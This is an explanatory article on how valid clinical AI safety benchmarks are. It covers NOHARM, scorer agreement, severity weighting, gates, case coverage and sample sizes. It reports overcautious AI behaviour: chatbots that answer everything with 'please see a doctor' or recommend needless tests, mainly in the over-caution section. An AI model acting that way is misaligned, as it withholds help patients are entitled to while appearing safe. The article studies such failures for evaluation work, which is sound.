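# Validity and Threats to Validity in Safety Benchmarks for Clinical AI

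## What a clinical AI safety benchmark measures and what makes it valid

A safety benchmark for clinical AI is a set of test situations and a method for scoring the responses. Developers, hospitals and researchers use it to estimate how often, and how badly, an AI system could harm patients. Most of these systems now use large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and generate new text. Benchmarks come from machine learning, where shared tests let anyone compare models. The theory of what such tests can show is older and comes mainly from psychology, where researchers have long had to defend scores for things nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. Clinical safety is also hard to observe, because it depends on how a system will behave across all the patients it is used for, and a reviewer can see only individual answers.

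Some clinical AI systems talk to patients. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* announced a chatbot service that US users can connect to their medical records. Other systems support clinicians' decisions by suggesting diagnoses, tests or treatments. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use language models. Agents act inside the software, for example by opening a chart, placing an order or sending a message. In November 2026, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduced such agents, which work across healthcare programs.

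The errors a benchmark has to catch depend on who, if anyone, reviews the output before it affects the patient. A patient may act on a chatbot's reply with no clinician involved, whereas a physician can reject a bad suggestion. An agent's order may take effect before anyone reads it. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) note of agents in general, in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, that a filter can stop a harmful sentence but cannot recall an email an agent has already sent. A reviewer judging an agent therefore needs its trajectory, the full record of its steps, as well as its final answer.

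### The parts of a benchmark

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. For clinical safety, it helps to divide this further into the cases, the system under test, the scorer and the rule for combining verdicts. All four are easy to identify in NOHARM, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues built.

The benchmark's cases are 100 written consultations in which a physician at an academic medical centre asked a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants in which physicians altered the details. The systems tested were 45 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical documents before answering. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, by how far benefit outweighed harm. A system's answer scores badly if it recommends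 harmful actions or leaves out needed ones. One measure is the share of cases in which the answer could lead to severe harm. Among the more recent systems, that share ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, compared with 37% for a hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing.

A benchmark score depends on the whole system under test, including its prompts, tools and safeguards, so the model's name alone does not fully describe that system. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt that encouraged complete recommendations, the general-purpose models improved and the clinical tools got worse.

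The scorer can matter even more. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the prompts and scorers of five general, non-clinical benchmarks of harmful requests, then tested 13 open models with every combination. Each model answered each prompt once, so all the scorers rated the same answers. In an extreme case, a benchmark's own scorer rated about 97% of the answers to its prompts unsafe, while a scorer from another benchmark, which required specific harmful detail, rated about 12% of them unsafe. Over the whole experiment, changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the prompts for 8 of the 13 models, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell consider only suggestive.

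Builders of clinical benchmarks have five grounds on which to rest a verdict:

- Clinicians can read the output and judge it, freely or with a rubric, which is a list of criteria that the output either meets or fails.
- A language model can read the output in their place, as a model judge.
- A program can run unit tests on the output, or carry out a state check, which inspects what the system did, for example which orders now stand in the record.
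- An independent oracle can supply the correct result from a source whose errors do not share an origin with the errors of the system under test.
- Formal verification uses a machine to prove that a stated property, the specification, holds for every possible input of a described system.

For years developers have reported their models' scores on medical examinations, which have the same parts as a benchmark but measure something other than safety. An examination score is usually the share of correct answers, so a harmless error and a fatal one each lose one mark. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Japan's licensing examination, which GPT-4 passed, although language models taking it sometimes chose options that a doctor must never choose. A multiple-choice question also lists the possible answers, so it cannot show whether a system would have left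 one out. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) adds that examiners refined these tests over decades by watching how people perform, so a pass may not mean the same for a model. In the paper's own trial, a pass was a weak guide to performance on hospital records.

### Validity belongs to the claim

Psychologists long ago stopped treating validity as a property of the test itself, though people still often speak of a benchmark as valid in this way. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A single test may support one inference well and another not at all. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) restated the position of his influential 1989 chapter, that validity lies in the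 meaning of the scores and in the actions people take because of them.

*HLTH26* (Pennic, 2026), a trade-press report on OpenAI's November products, has "99% Clinical Safety Benchmarks" in its headline. If the figure is the share of outputs that some scorer passed, it only supports a claim about how that scorer rated those outputs. Further evidence would be needed to show that physicians agree with the scorer and that the cases resemble what users will ask, and still more to conclude that patients come to little harm. The 99% could be accurate even if one or more of these further claims were false.

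A developer might conclude from a benchmark of 100 patient questions about medicines that a chatbot gives safe advice about medicines. The steps from the benchmark result to that conclusion require evidence, and the traditional kinds of validity are names for that evidence.

**Content validity** concerns whether the cases fairly sample the situations that the claim covers. Cronbach and Meehl describe establishing it by defining a universe of items and then sampling from it systematically. If all 100 questions are about adults who are not pregnant, the score does not measure how safely the AI handles children's doses or drugs that can damage a fetus.

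**Construct validity** is the degree to which a score measures what it claims to measure, in this case the safety of the advice. Messick identified two main threats to it. The test may be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or too broad and pick up something irrelevant. A medicines benchmark that penalises wrong advice but never missing advice is too narrow. It could miss most severe errors, since omissions made up more than 80% of them in NOHARM. If its scorer also favours long replies, the benchmark is too broad as well, and some of the difference between two chatbots' scores comes only from length.

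**Criterion validity** is how well benchmark scores agree with an outside measure, called the criterion. For example, pharmacists might review real conversations from several chatbots, and the developer could check whether the chatbots with poor benchmark scores gave more harmful advice. Cronbach and Meehl call this concurrent validity when both measurements happen at about the same time, and predictive validity when the outside measure comes later. They warn that the criterion may be no better than the test. Incident reports, for instance, contain only the harm that someone noticed and recorded. They argue that when no criterion is fully adequate, an investigator has to turn to construct validity and assemble indirect evidence.

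Comparing benchmarks with each other provides one form of indirect evidence. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order, and more similarly than two that measure different things. Desai and colleagues compared 56 benchmarks using 53 models and found that benchmarks that share a safety concept often agree only weakly. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four agent-safety benchmarks and found no evidence of a common ranking. Neither set of results comes from clinical benchmarks, and a low correlation is hard to interpret. The four agent benchmarks covered different risks, so perhaps their rankings should differ. Cronbach and Meehl noted in 1955 that when two tests disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea that both were supposed to measure. Still, the results are enough to rule out treating "safety" as a single quantity that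 any safety benchmark will measure.

**Reliability** is the consistency of a score when the measurement is repeated. If two pharmacists give opposite verdicts on the same reply about ibuprofen, or the chatbot answers the same question differently on a second run, the score is partly noise. Consistency alone is little evidence of validity, since a scorer that passes every reply, including the unsafe ones, is perfectly consistent.

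**Internal validity** matters when someone makes a causal claim. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), Campbell and Stanley define it as whether the treatment made a difference in this particular experiment. Most later lists of threats to validity descend from that chapter. Suppose a developer adds a safety filter and the unsafe rate falls from 6% to 3%. The filter may have caused the drop, but if the developer also updated the model judge between the two runs, the change in scoring may have caused it instead. Campbell and Stanley list this threat as instrumentation.

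Several of their other threats also apply here. Someone who reruns the worst cases from a first run will usually see improvement, because the bad results were partly due to chance (statistical regression). Missing outputs correspond to what they call experimental mortality, the loss of subjects from a comparison. For example, *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) scored the 2,849 valid responses to 3,000 questions. The missing 5% may not have biased the results, but where the unsafe rate is also around 5%, a builder should find out what those responses were.

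**External validity** is the extent to which a finding holds for other populations, settings and measurements. A result from questions that pharmacists wrote in tidy English may not hold for the questions patients type themselves. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) divide the assumptions behind such generalisations into those about the task and those about outcomes. Builders can test assumptions about the task, such as who writes the questions, by comparing the benchmark with real conversations. Assumptions about outcomes, such as whether patients follow the advice, depend on human behaviour that no benchmark contains.

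Messick held that content and criterion evidence are both part of construct validity, and many measurement specialists now agree. The separate names are still useful as a checklist, though benchmark builders often skip it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

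### One hundred outputs

Every score also depends on how often the scorer is right. To find out, a builder compares its verdicts with a reference standard, the verdict that the builder treats as correct, often the agreed view of several clinicians. Suppose the chatbot has answered its 100 questions about medicines and, by the reference standard, six answers are unsafe. That is a realistic number: *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patient questions unsafe. The verdicts fall out like this:

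| | Scorer: unsafe | Scorer: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference standard: unsafe** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Reference standard: safe** | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| **Total** | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The scorer agrees with the reference standard on 92 of the 100 outputs (2 unsafe and 90 safe), so agreement is 92%. Prevalence, the share of outputs that are unsafe, is 6%. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe outputs that the scorer flags, 2 out of 6, or 33%. The scorer passes the other four unsafe outputs, and these errors are called false-safe verdicts. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe outputs that the scorer wrongly flags, 4 out of 94, or about 4%.

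The 92% agreement is high only because most outputs are safe. A scorer that passed every output would reach 94% agreement and catch none of the unsafe ones. The errors don't show in the overall score either. The scorer with 92% agreement flags six outputs, and six are unsafe, so the benchmark would report the correct unsafe rate of 6%, even though four of the six flags are on safe outputs.

Kappa is the usual correction for agreement that would arise by chance. If two raters each call 6% of outputs unsafe and do so independently, they will agree on 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887 of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond that level, divided by the most that was available:

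κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29

On this scale 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The scorer that passes everything gets 0.

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, and *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* gives this as a reason for clinicians' long dissatisfaction with it. One cause is the proportion of unsafe outputs. If half of the 100 outputs were unsafe and the scorer made the same eight errors, four of each type, agreement would still be 92% but kappa would be 0.84. If instead only one output in a hundred were unsafe and the scorer kept its original sensitivity and false-alarm rate, agreement would rise to about 95% while kappa would drop to about 0.11. A kappa from one set of outputs is therefore a poor guide to another set with a different prevalence.

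Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate do not shift automatically with prevalence, although they can change if the new unsafe outputs are harder to spot. Sensitivity here is based on only six unsafe outputs. The scorer caught two of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 70%, so the builder has learned little about how much harm the scorer misses. None of these statistics reflects the severity of the four misses, one of which might lead to a rash and another to a death.

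## Defining harm and adding up harms into a score

Before a benchmark's builders can weigh harms of different severity, such as a rash and a death, someone has to write down the claim that the final score is meant to support. A usable claim specifies the system, its users, the harms that count and how often they may happen. "The chatbot gives safe advice" leaves out most of this. A usable version would be "When adults ask this chatbot about over-the-counter painkillers, fewer than 1 in 200 replies could put them in hospital if they follow the advice." It specifies all four, and the builders can use it to decide which cases to write and which errors to look for.

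Without such a statement, people read different claims into the same results. After the NOHARM researchers revised their benchmark in July 2026, AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) announced that the company's clinical search tool had come first on the main score and had the lowest severe-harm rate, 2.9%. Doximity, a competitor, announced that its product had come first on what it called the study's real-world clinical sample. Both may be right, because they cited rankings from different parts of the benchmark. A hospital can't tell from either ranking whether a product is safe enough for its own clinics.

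The questions in NOHARM came from physicians who were unsure enough to consult a specialist. From 16,399 such consultations at Stanford Health Care, Wu and colleagues selected ten in each of ten specialties, looking for enough detail and clinical significance. They warn against reading the results as rates of events in real care. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, nonetheless treated the figures for general-purpose models, which run from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, as a measure of the danger to the public. They took them to mean that even the best model gives a potentially very harmful answer to health questions almost one time in ten. Patients ask many easier questions, though they may also leave out facts that a physician would include, so the rate for patients could be lower or higher.

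### Which harms count, and how badly

A harm of commission comes from recommending or doing something wrong, such as prescribing penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. A harm of omission comes from leaving out something the patient needed, such as an urgent scan. One mistake can be both. A chatbot that tells someone with a drooping face and slurred speech to see a doctor on Monday has both recommended a dangerous delay and failed to send them to hospital. If a rubric has a criterion for each type of harm, the same mistake counts twice.

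Builders also have to decide which kinds of harm to count. Wu and colleagues told their raters to consider only medical harm to the patient and to ignore costs. *No-Harm-Jury* also scores psychological harm, economic harm, and harm to a patient's autonomy. If a chatbot steers people to an expensive clinic when a cheaper one would treat them equally well, only *No-Harm-Jury* would count that as harm.

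For severity, most builders borrow from scales that hospitals use to classify incidents. The World Health Organization's patient-safety classification has five degrees: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Mild harm is brief and needs little or no treatment. Moderate harm needs further treatment or a longer hospital stay, or leaves some lasting damage. Severe harm calls for a life-saving or other major intervention, shortens life or causes major permanent damage. For medication errors, many American hospitals use an index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). It has nine categories, lettered A to I:

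| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have led to an error |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient |
| C, D | The error reached the patient without harm; in D, staff had to monitor the patient or step in to be sure of that |
| E, F | Temporary harm that needed treatment (E) or a hospital stay (F) |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed an intervention to stay alive |
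| I | Death |

Both scales grade what happened to a patient, but most benchmarks involve no patient. Suppose a system suggests ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner. On the NCC MERP index, this is category B if a pharmacist catches it and category I if the patient bleeds to death, although the system made the same error both times. A benchmark without patients can therefore grade only potential harm, meaning what could plausibly follow if someone acted on the output. Actual harm also depends on what happens after the answer is given. As an invented example, if 10% of answers contain a severe error, users act on 30% of those errors, and severe harm follows in 20% of those cases, then 0.6% of answers lead to severe harm. The last two percentages would differ greatly between a specialist and a frightened parent, so builders who grade potential harm should say who they assume will act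 on the answer.

### How NOHARM gets from free text to harm

A system tested on NOHARM receives the written consultation and replies with a management plan in its own words. To score these plans automatically, Wu and colleagues first built a list of recommendations a plan might contain. They asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations on each case, which produced 17,278 options. A physician merged the near-duplicates, leaving the 4,249 that the specialists rated.

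Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option without seeing each other's ratings, which makes 12,747 ratings in all. They used a nine-point scale adapted from the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, an established procedure for judging whether a treatment's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. In NOHARM the same number also gives the severity:

| Rating | Meaning | Error | Severity of the error |
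|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Severe, moderate, mild |
| 6, 5, 4 | Uncertain | None | None |
| 3, 2, 1 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Mild, moderate, severe |

There is no separate level for death. The raters agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate options, but agreement only required the three ratings to fall within a three-point range. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement even though they describe a mild, a moderate and a severe omission. Wu and colleagues were stricter about severity, counting an error as severe only if all three raters called it severe and otherwise lowering it one level. The published severe-harm rates are therefore somewhat conservative, since they exclude errors that only two of the three specialists considered severe.

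A language model then splits the system's plan into separate actions and matches them to the options, and a second model corrects the matches. Each option counts as fully, partially or not addressed. The model judges agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another (kappa 0.80 and 0.78). The judge may still wrongly record an omission if a plan implies an action without stating it. The score also uses only recommendations that match an option, so it may leave out a dangerous suggestion that none of the eight models or the reviewing physicians thought of.

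The main score is a severity-weighted F1, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the system's matched recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the system recommended. Both use weights of 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe, with a smaller weight for uncertain actions. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

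Suppose a case has four appropriate actions, weighted by the harm of omitting them: one severe (24), two moderate (8 each) and one mild (1), for a total of 41. One system recommends the severe action, one moderate action and the mild one, which earns 33, but also makes a moderately harmful suggestion (8). Its recall is 33/41 and its precision is 33/(33 + 8), so both are 0.80, and so is F1. A second system makes the same harmful suggestion and recommends both moderate actions and the mild one, but misses the severe one. Its recall is 17/41, or 0.41, its precision is 17/25, or 0.68, and its F1 is 0.52. NOHARM then sets the score for the case to zero if the system made any severe error.

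The first version of the benchmark, from 2025, had three separate measures. Safety was a severity-weighted index of harm avoided. Completeness was the share of cases in which the system recommended every action whose omission would cause at least moderate harm. Restraint was the share of appropriate recommendations among those that were either appropriate or uncertain, so a system lost points for recommending tests of doubtful value. OpenAI's o3 mini had the highest Restraint of the models tested, 69.3%, and the lowest Completeness, 28.2%. It made relatively few doubtful recommendations but left out at least one important action in most cases. A single F1 score simplifies the leaderboard, but a system that omits important actions can get the same score as one that recommends too many doubtful ones.

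The revision also changed individual models' standing. In the first version, Llama 4 Maverick was one of five systems with statistically indistinguishable shares of cases containing a severe error, the lowest of which was about 9%. In the revised version, Llama 4 Maverick's share is 24.5%. Meta published the model's weights in 2025, so the model was presumably the same both times, and most of the difference probably comes from changes in testing and scoring. Anyone quoting a NOHARM figure should give the benchmark version along with the model.

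### Compared with doing nothing, and with physicians

In the first version, a reference model that only offered reassurance represented the adviser who recommends nothing. It made 29 severe errors over the 100 cases, while the two worst language models made about 40 each. By that count, a physician would have done better to consult nobody than either of those models.

Counting cases instead of errors reverses the result. The paper reports a number needed to harm, here the average number of cases it takes to find one with at least one severe error. It was 3.5 for the reference model, 4.5 for the worst language model and 11.5 for the best. Dividing 100 by these numbers gives about 29, 22 and 9 affected cases. The reference model therefore made roughly one error per affected case, while the models with 40 errors had them in at most 22 cases, which is at least 1.8 per affected case.

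The choice between counting affected cases and counting severe errors depends on whether a second severe error makes things worse for the same patient. If a plan misses two tests that would each have revealed the same infection, the second omission adds little harm. If a plan misses the infection and also recommends a drug that could stop the patient's heart, the second error adds a lot. Counting affected cases scores both plans the same as a plan with one severe error, while counting errors scores both as twice as bad. The revised version reports the share of affected cases.

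Doing nothing is a weak baseline, because a physician who gets no advice still has their own judgement. In the first version, ten internal medicine physicians answered 30 of the cases using ordinary references but no AI. On Safety, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. The average model scored much higher than the physicians on Completeness, and there was no clear difference on Restraint. The physicians were all generalists answering questions that another physician had sent to a specialist, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would compare with specialists.

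For the revised version, Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 101 attending physicians from several generalist fields. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI significantly improved the scores of their plans, although many physicians hardly used it. The randomised comparison measured the effect of being given access, so it doesn't establish AMBOSS's broader conclusion that clinicians who use good AI support effectively outperform those who don't. The physicians who chose to use the AI may have differed in skill from those who didn't, or had different cases, and the researchers call their comparison based on actual use exploratory and non-causal. The plans were also scored with the benchmark's own rubrics and model judges, so the trial cannot show that the rubrics capture harm to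 patients.

### Averages, weights, worst cases and gates

The rule for combining verdicts can change a score as much as the verdicts do. Suppose a man asks two chatbots about crushing chest pain, and a rubric has eleven criteria for each reply. The first chatbot meets ten, including asking about his other symptoms, explaining the possible causes and avoiding jargon, but never tells him to call an ambulance. The second tells him to call an ambulance and fails only to suggest a follow-up visit with his own doctor. In the table below, the ambulance criterion has the larger weight and the other ten each have a weight of 1.

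| Rule | No ambulance | No follow-up visit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10/11 = 0.91 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| Ambulance weighted 5 | 10/15 = 0.67 | 14/15 = 0.93 |
| Ambulance weighted 24 | 10/34 = 0.29 | 33/34 = 0.97 |
| Gate on the ambulance criterion | 0 | 0.91 |

A plain average weights every criterion equally, so a model can make up for failing to call an ambulance by avoiding jargon. Few clinicians would accept that trade-off if asked directly, but benchmark builders make it by default when they average a rubric that mixes safety with style.

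Severity weights still allow the trade, but more severe errors count for more. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents CSEDB, a benchmark with weights from 1 to 5. Missing a life-threatening symptom has weight 5, and misreading a test report has weight 1. CSEDB has 2,069 open-ended questions from 26 clinical departments and uses 30 metrics, 17 for safety and 13 for effectiveness. The six models tested in mid-2025 averaged 54.7% on safety and 62.3% on effectiveness, and performance dropped by 13.3% in high-risk scenarios. The top scorer was MedGPT, a medical model made by Medlinker, with which at least one author is affiliated.

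Wang and colleagues call their two groups of metrics gates, but the published overall scores appear to be weighted averages. The safety weights add up to 69 and the effectiveness weights to 34, and combining the two average scores in that proportion gives the reported overall average of 57.2%. If the safety score is also a weighted average, a model that failed every question about absolutely contraindicated drugs and passed everything else would lose 5 of the 69 points and still score 93% on safety.

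The weights are hard to defend. In CSEDB the most serious failures count five times as much as the least serious, and in NOHARM a severe harm counts 24 times as much as a mild one. Wu and colleagues chose the NOHARM weights by looking for values that kept the ranking of models stable. This is a sensible way to keep a leaderboard from depending on an arbitrary choice, but it isn't evidence that 24 mild harms are as bad as one severe one. Nobody asked patients how they would weigh these harms, and they might well choose a different ratio.

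A worst-case rule scores a system by its lowest result across several attempts. NOHARM applies this rule to variants of each case. A language model proposed changes to the case, specialists picked ten that should not affect the advice, and the "floor" score is the system's result on the worst variant. The rule reflects a judgement that patients should not get worse care because of how someone wrote up their history. Worst-case scores depend heavily on the number of attempts, so they are only comparable when that number is the same. A system that gives an unsafe answer 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts and a 64% chance in twenty.

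A gate sets the score to zero after one safety-critical failure, whatever else the answer got right. This is closest to how clinicians talk about errors that must never happen. But an answer with one critical failure scores the same as an answer with five, so a developer who fixes four of the five sees no improvement in the score. Gates also magnify the scorer's mistakes. If a scorer wrongly fails 4% of safe answers on each of five critical criteria, and these mistakes are independent, about 18% of safe answers will score zero.

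Most benchmarks then average the gated scores over all their cases, which lets high scores on some cases offset zeros on others, the kind of trade the gate was meant to prevent. A system that scores 0 on three cases and 1 on the other 97 has an overall score of 0.97. Readers who care about those three cases need a separate count of them.

In NOHARM, the models rank almost identically with and without the gate (a rank correlation of 0.99), presumably because models that make more severe errors also do worse on everything else. The gate may therefore matter little to a buyer choosing between two products, but it matters more to someone deciding whether a score is high enough for a product to be used with patients.

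### Over-caution

A benchmark that counts only dangerous advice favors a system that gives no advice. A chatbot that answers every question with "please see a doctor" makes few errors of commission, and a gate that checks only for harmful recommendations will never block it. Scoring omissions catches much of this, which is why the adviser that recommends nothing does so badly in NOHARM. *IatroBench* (2026) is devoted to such failures and grades the harm of each omission from 0 to 4.

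The opposite kind of caution, recommending too much, is harder to detect. A system that orders every plausible test will seldom miss an important one. Some of the extra tests and referrals will count as inappropriate; in NOHARM's example of a simple urinary infection, sending the patient to the emergency room is an error. But many will fall in the uncertain range, where they carry little penalty, and the raters were told to ignore expense. Wu and colleagues therefore also reduce recall when a reply is longer than the longest expert-derived reference answer. In CSEDB, needless MRI scans for back pain lower the effectiveness score but not the safety score.

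Including patients who need no urgent care is a more direct check. The *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, from the clinical software company Cortico Health Technologies, tests whether a model flags the patients who need prompt attention. Of its 900 synthetic patients, 640 are serious and 260 are benign. A model that flagged everyone would catch all 640 and get 71% of its decisions right, but it would also raise 260 false alarms. Most clinics see a far smaller share of serious cases. If 10 patients in 1,000 were serious, a model that flagged 5% of the others would send about 50 people for urgent care they did not need.

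## Choosing the cases: coverage, sample size and leakage into training

A benchmark can detect a harm only if at least one of its cases gives the system a chance to cause it. Someone testing a chatbot that advises on painkillers could write hundreds of questions about headaches and, if none involved a patient on blood thinners, never learn that it recommends ibuprofen to these patients. Adding more questions like these would make the score more precise without revealing the problem.

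### Where cases come from

Real records and consultations contain the gaps and irrelevant details of actual care, along with patients' private information. For NOHARM, physicians altered ages, lab values, medication lists and other details that did not affect the advice, so that nobody could trace a case to a patient. Wu and colleagues report that specialists then adjusted the recommendations or added missing details in 61% of cases. The added details made the cases fairer to score but filled some of the gaps that make real consultations risky.

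Medical forums are a cheaper source of real cases. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from four online communities where verified physicians reply. It had 2,756 cases in English and Chinese at publication. Language models extract the patient's story and the physician's advice, then discard the case if medical literature contradicts the advice. This removes bad advice, but it may also remove cases where a good physician had reason to depart from the guidelines.

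Clinicians can also write cases about invented patients. This avoids most privacy problems, and the writer knows which hazard each case contains. But it takes a lot of expert time. More than 35 clinicians contributed to the 333 tasks in *KlinikeBench* (2026) and to their evaluation. Invented cases also tend to include the facts that matter, whereas a real patient may not know which facts those are.

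A simulated patient who answers questions tests whether the system asks for the facts it needs. Each KlinikeBench task includes one, along with clinical tools. The best of 31 models completed fewer than 30% of the tasks, even though diagnostic accuracy reached 90.7%. Some models diagnosed well from a complete chart but did much worse when they had to interview the patient.

Patients simulated by language models cost almost nothing to generate, but they resemble each other too closely. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models playing psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total scores on symptom questionnaires. The real people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times more. On a nine-question depression scale, simulated patients with high totals answered "not at all" to at most 4.5% of questions, compared with 10–15% for real people. An AI that assumed every depressed patient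 had every symptom would do well with these simulated patients but badly in a clinic. The models also portrayed more severe illness than they were told to. When told to play someone mildly depressed, they produced a median total of 12, although the mild range ends at 9. Giving the model a real person's symptom profile to put into words restored half to two thirds of the variation in interviews.

| Source | Realism | Privacy | Known answer | Cost |
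|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records and consultations | High, less so after editing | Someone must remove identifying details | Experts must judge whether the recorded care was right | High |
| Clinician-written cases | Often tidier than real care | Little risk | The writer sets it | High |
| Simulators | Test questioning, but replies may be unnatural | Little risk if the patient is invented | Clear for scripted facts, less so when the conversation strays | High to build, low to rerun |
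| Model-generated patients | Too uniform | Little risk, unless based on real profiles | Uncertain until a clinician checks | Very low |

### From a list of hazards to a coverage plan

A coverage plan lists the situations a benchmark must include and how many cases each one gets. Builders can start from the claim they want to support and ask how the system could cause harm within it. Incident reports, drug labels and clinicians' experience all supply hazards. For a chatbot that advises adults on painkillers, part of the plan might look like this:

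| Hazard | Case with the hazard | Matching case without it |
|---|---|---|
| Double dosing | A man taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol asks about adding paracetamol tablets | His cold remedy contains no paracetamol |
| Drug interaction | A woman on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks about ibuprofen for a sore knee | She takes no other medicines |
| Missed emergency | The worst headache of someone's life began suddenly an hour ago | Someone has their usual mild headache after a long day |

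The builder then varies how each hazard appears. The woman might mention warfarin in her first sentence, bury it in a long message, or leave it out so that the chatbot has to ask. The builder can also vary age, language and the length of the conversation. The combinations multiply quickly, so most of the cases should cover severe or common hazards. Any list will miss hazards that nobody thought of, which is a good reason to add a random sample of real questions.

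The correct response to the cases in the right-hand column is restraint, so a chatbot that sends every user to hospital will get them wrong. The two cases in each pair differ in one fact, so the builder can also see whether the chatbot reacts to the hazard or just to the word "headache".

Restraint can also mean withholding a treatment that the patient wants. In one NOHARM case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion but wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and involving her oncologist and an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead more slowly, with drugs to dampen the reaction, which Wu and colleagues present as the weaker answer.

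Readers need the coverage plan to know which claims a score can support. Raman and colleagues propose that benchmarks come with "BenchmarkCards", which document their assumptions. A card could also list the situations the builders knowingly left out.

### What 18,707 health queries cover

Few benchmarks for consumer chatbots describe their coverage, so a team at Apple measured it in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026). The team began with 20,034 queries from six public benchmarks. Two contain search-engine questions, one contains forum posts, one contains simulated conversations, and two contain questions about data from wearable devices. Removing queries that seemed to come from health professionals left 18,707.

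GPT-5.2 labelled each query in 16 fields, such as the user's age group, the medical topic and the kind of data included. The researchers used simple rules to label the wearable queries. To check the labels, they had Claude Opus 4.5 label 4,967 of the same queries, and the two models agreed 90% of the time (kappa 0.77). Two physicians also reviewed 80 queries and found 97% of the labels reasonable.

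| Content | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results | 981 | 5.2% |
| Imaging reports | 702 | 3.8% |
| Text copied from a medical record | 110 | 0.6% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 73 | 0.39% |
| Self-harm | 36 | 0.19% |
| Children | 1,190 | 6.4% |
| Adults over 65 | 861 | 4.6% |
| Managing a chronic disease | 1,037 | 5.5% |

Some of these shares are rough. Many people don't mention their age, so the true share of older users is probably higher. The pooled figures also depend on which benchmarks the team included. The wearable benchmarks contributed 3,271 queries, 17% of the total, but these cover only 857 synthetic people, with several questions about each. Excluding these queries would raise the share with laboratory results from 5.2% to about 6.4%, which is still low.

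What counts as too low depends on what people ask chatbots. Rajkomar and colleagues compare the queries with visits to American doctors' offices, where chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits. They acknowledge that the comparison is approximate. People may take different problems to a chatbot than to a doctor, so logs of real conversations would be a better guide.

The gaps weaken content validity for broad claims. A benchmark about sleep does not need to include suicidal users, but a developer who cites a high average across these six benchmarks as evidence of safe health advice relies on very few cases for some of the most dangerous situations. Of the 73 queries about suicidal thoughts, 62 came from forum posts and only nine from the conversational benchmark, the one closest to how people use a chatbot. The benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about whether chatbots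 do worse in these situations. The study doesn't show this either, because it examined questions and not answers.

### How many cases a rare harm needs

Even if a chatbot handled all nine of those conversations safely, its true failure rate in such conversations could plausibly be as high as 28%. This is because, if the cases are independent, a system that makes a severe error with probability p on each case has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n cases without one.

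With an error rate of 2%, a system has a 13% chance of getting through 100 cases without an error, so a clean result would not be very surprising. With a rate of 3%, the chance is under 5%. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean result is exactly 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 100 clean cases it is 2.95%. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. Turned around, it gives the number of cases a builder needs:

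| Rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 470 |
| 0.5% | 598 | about 950 |
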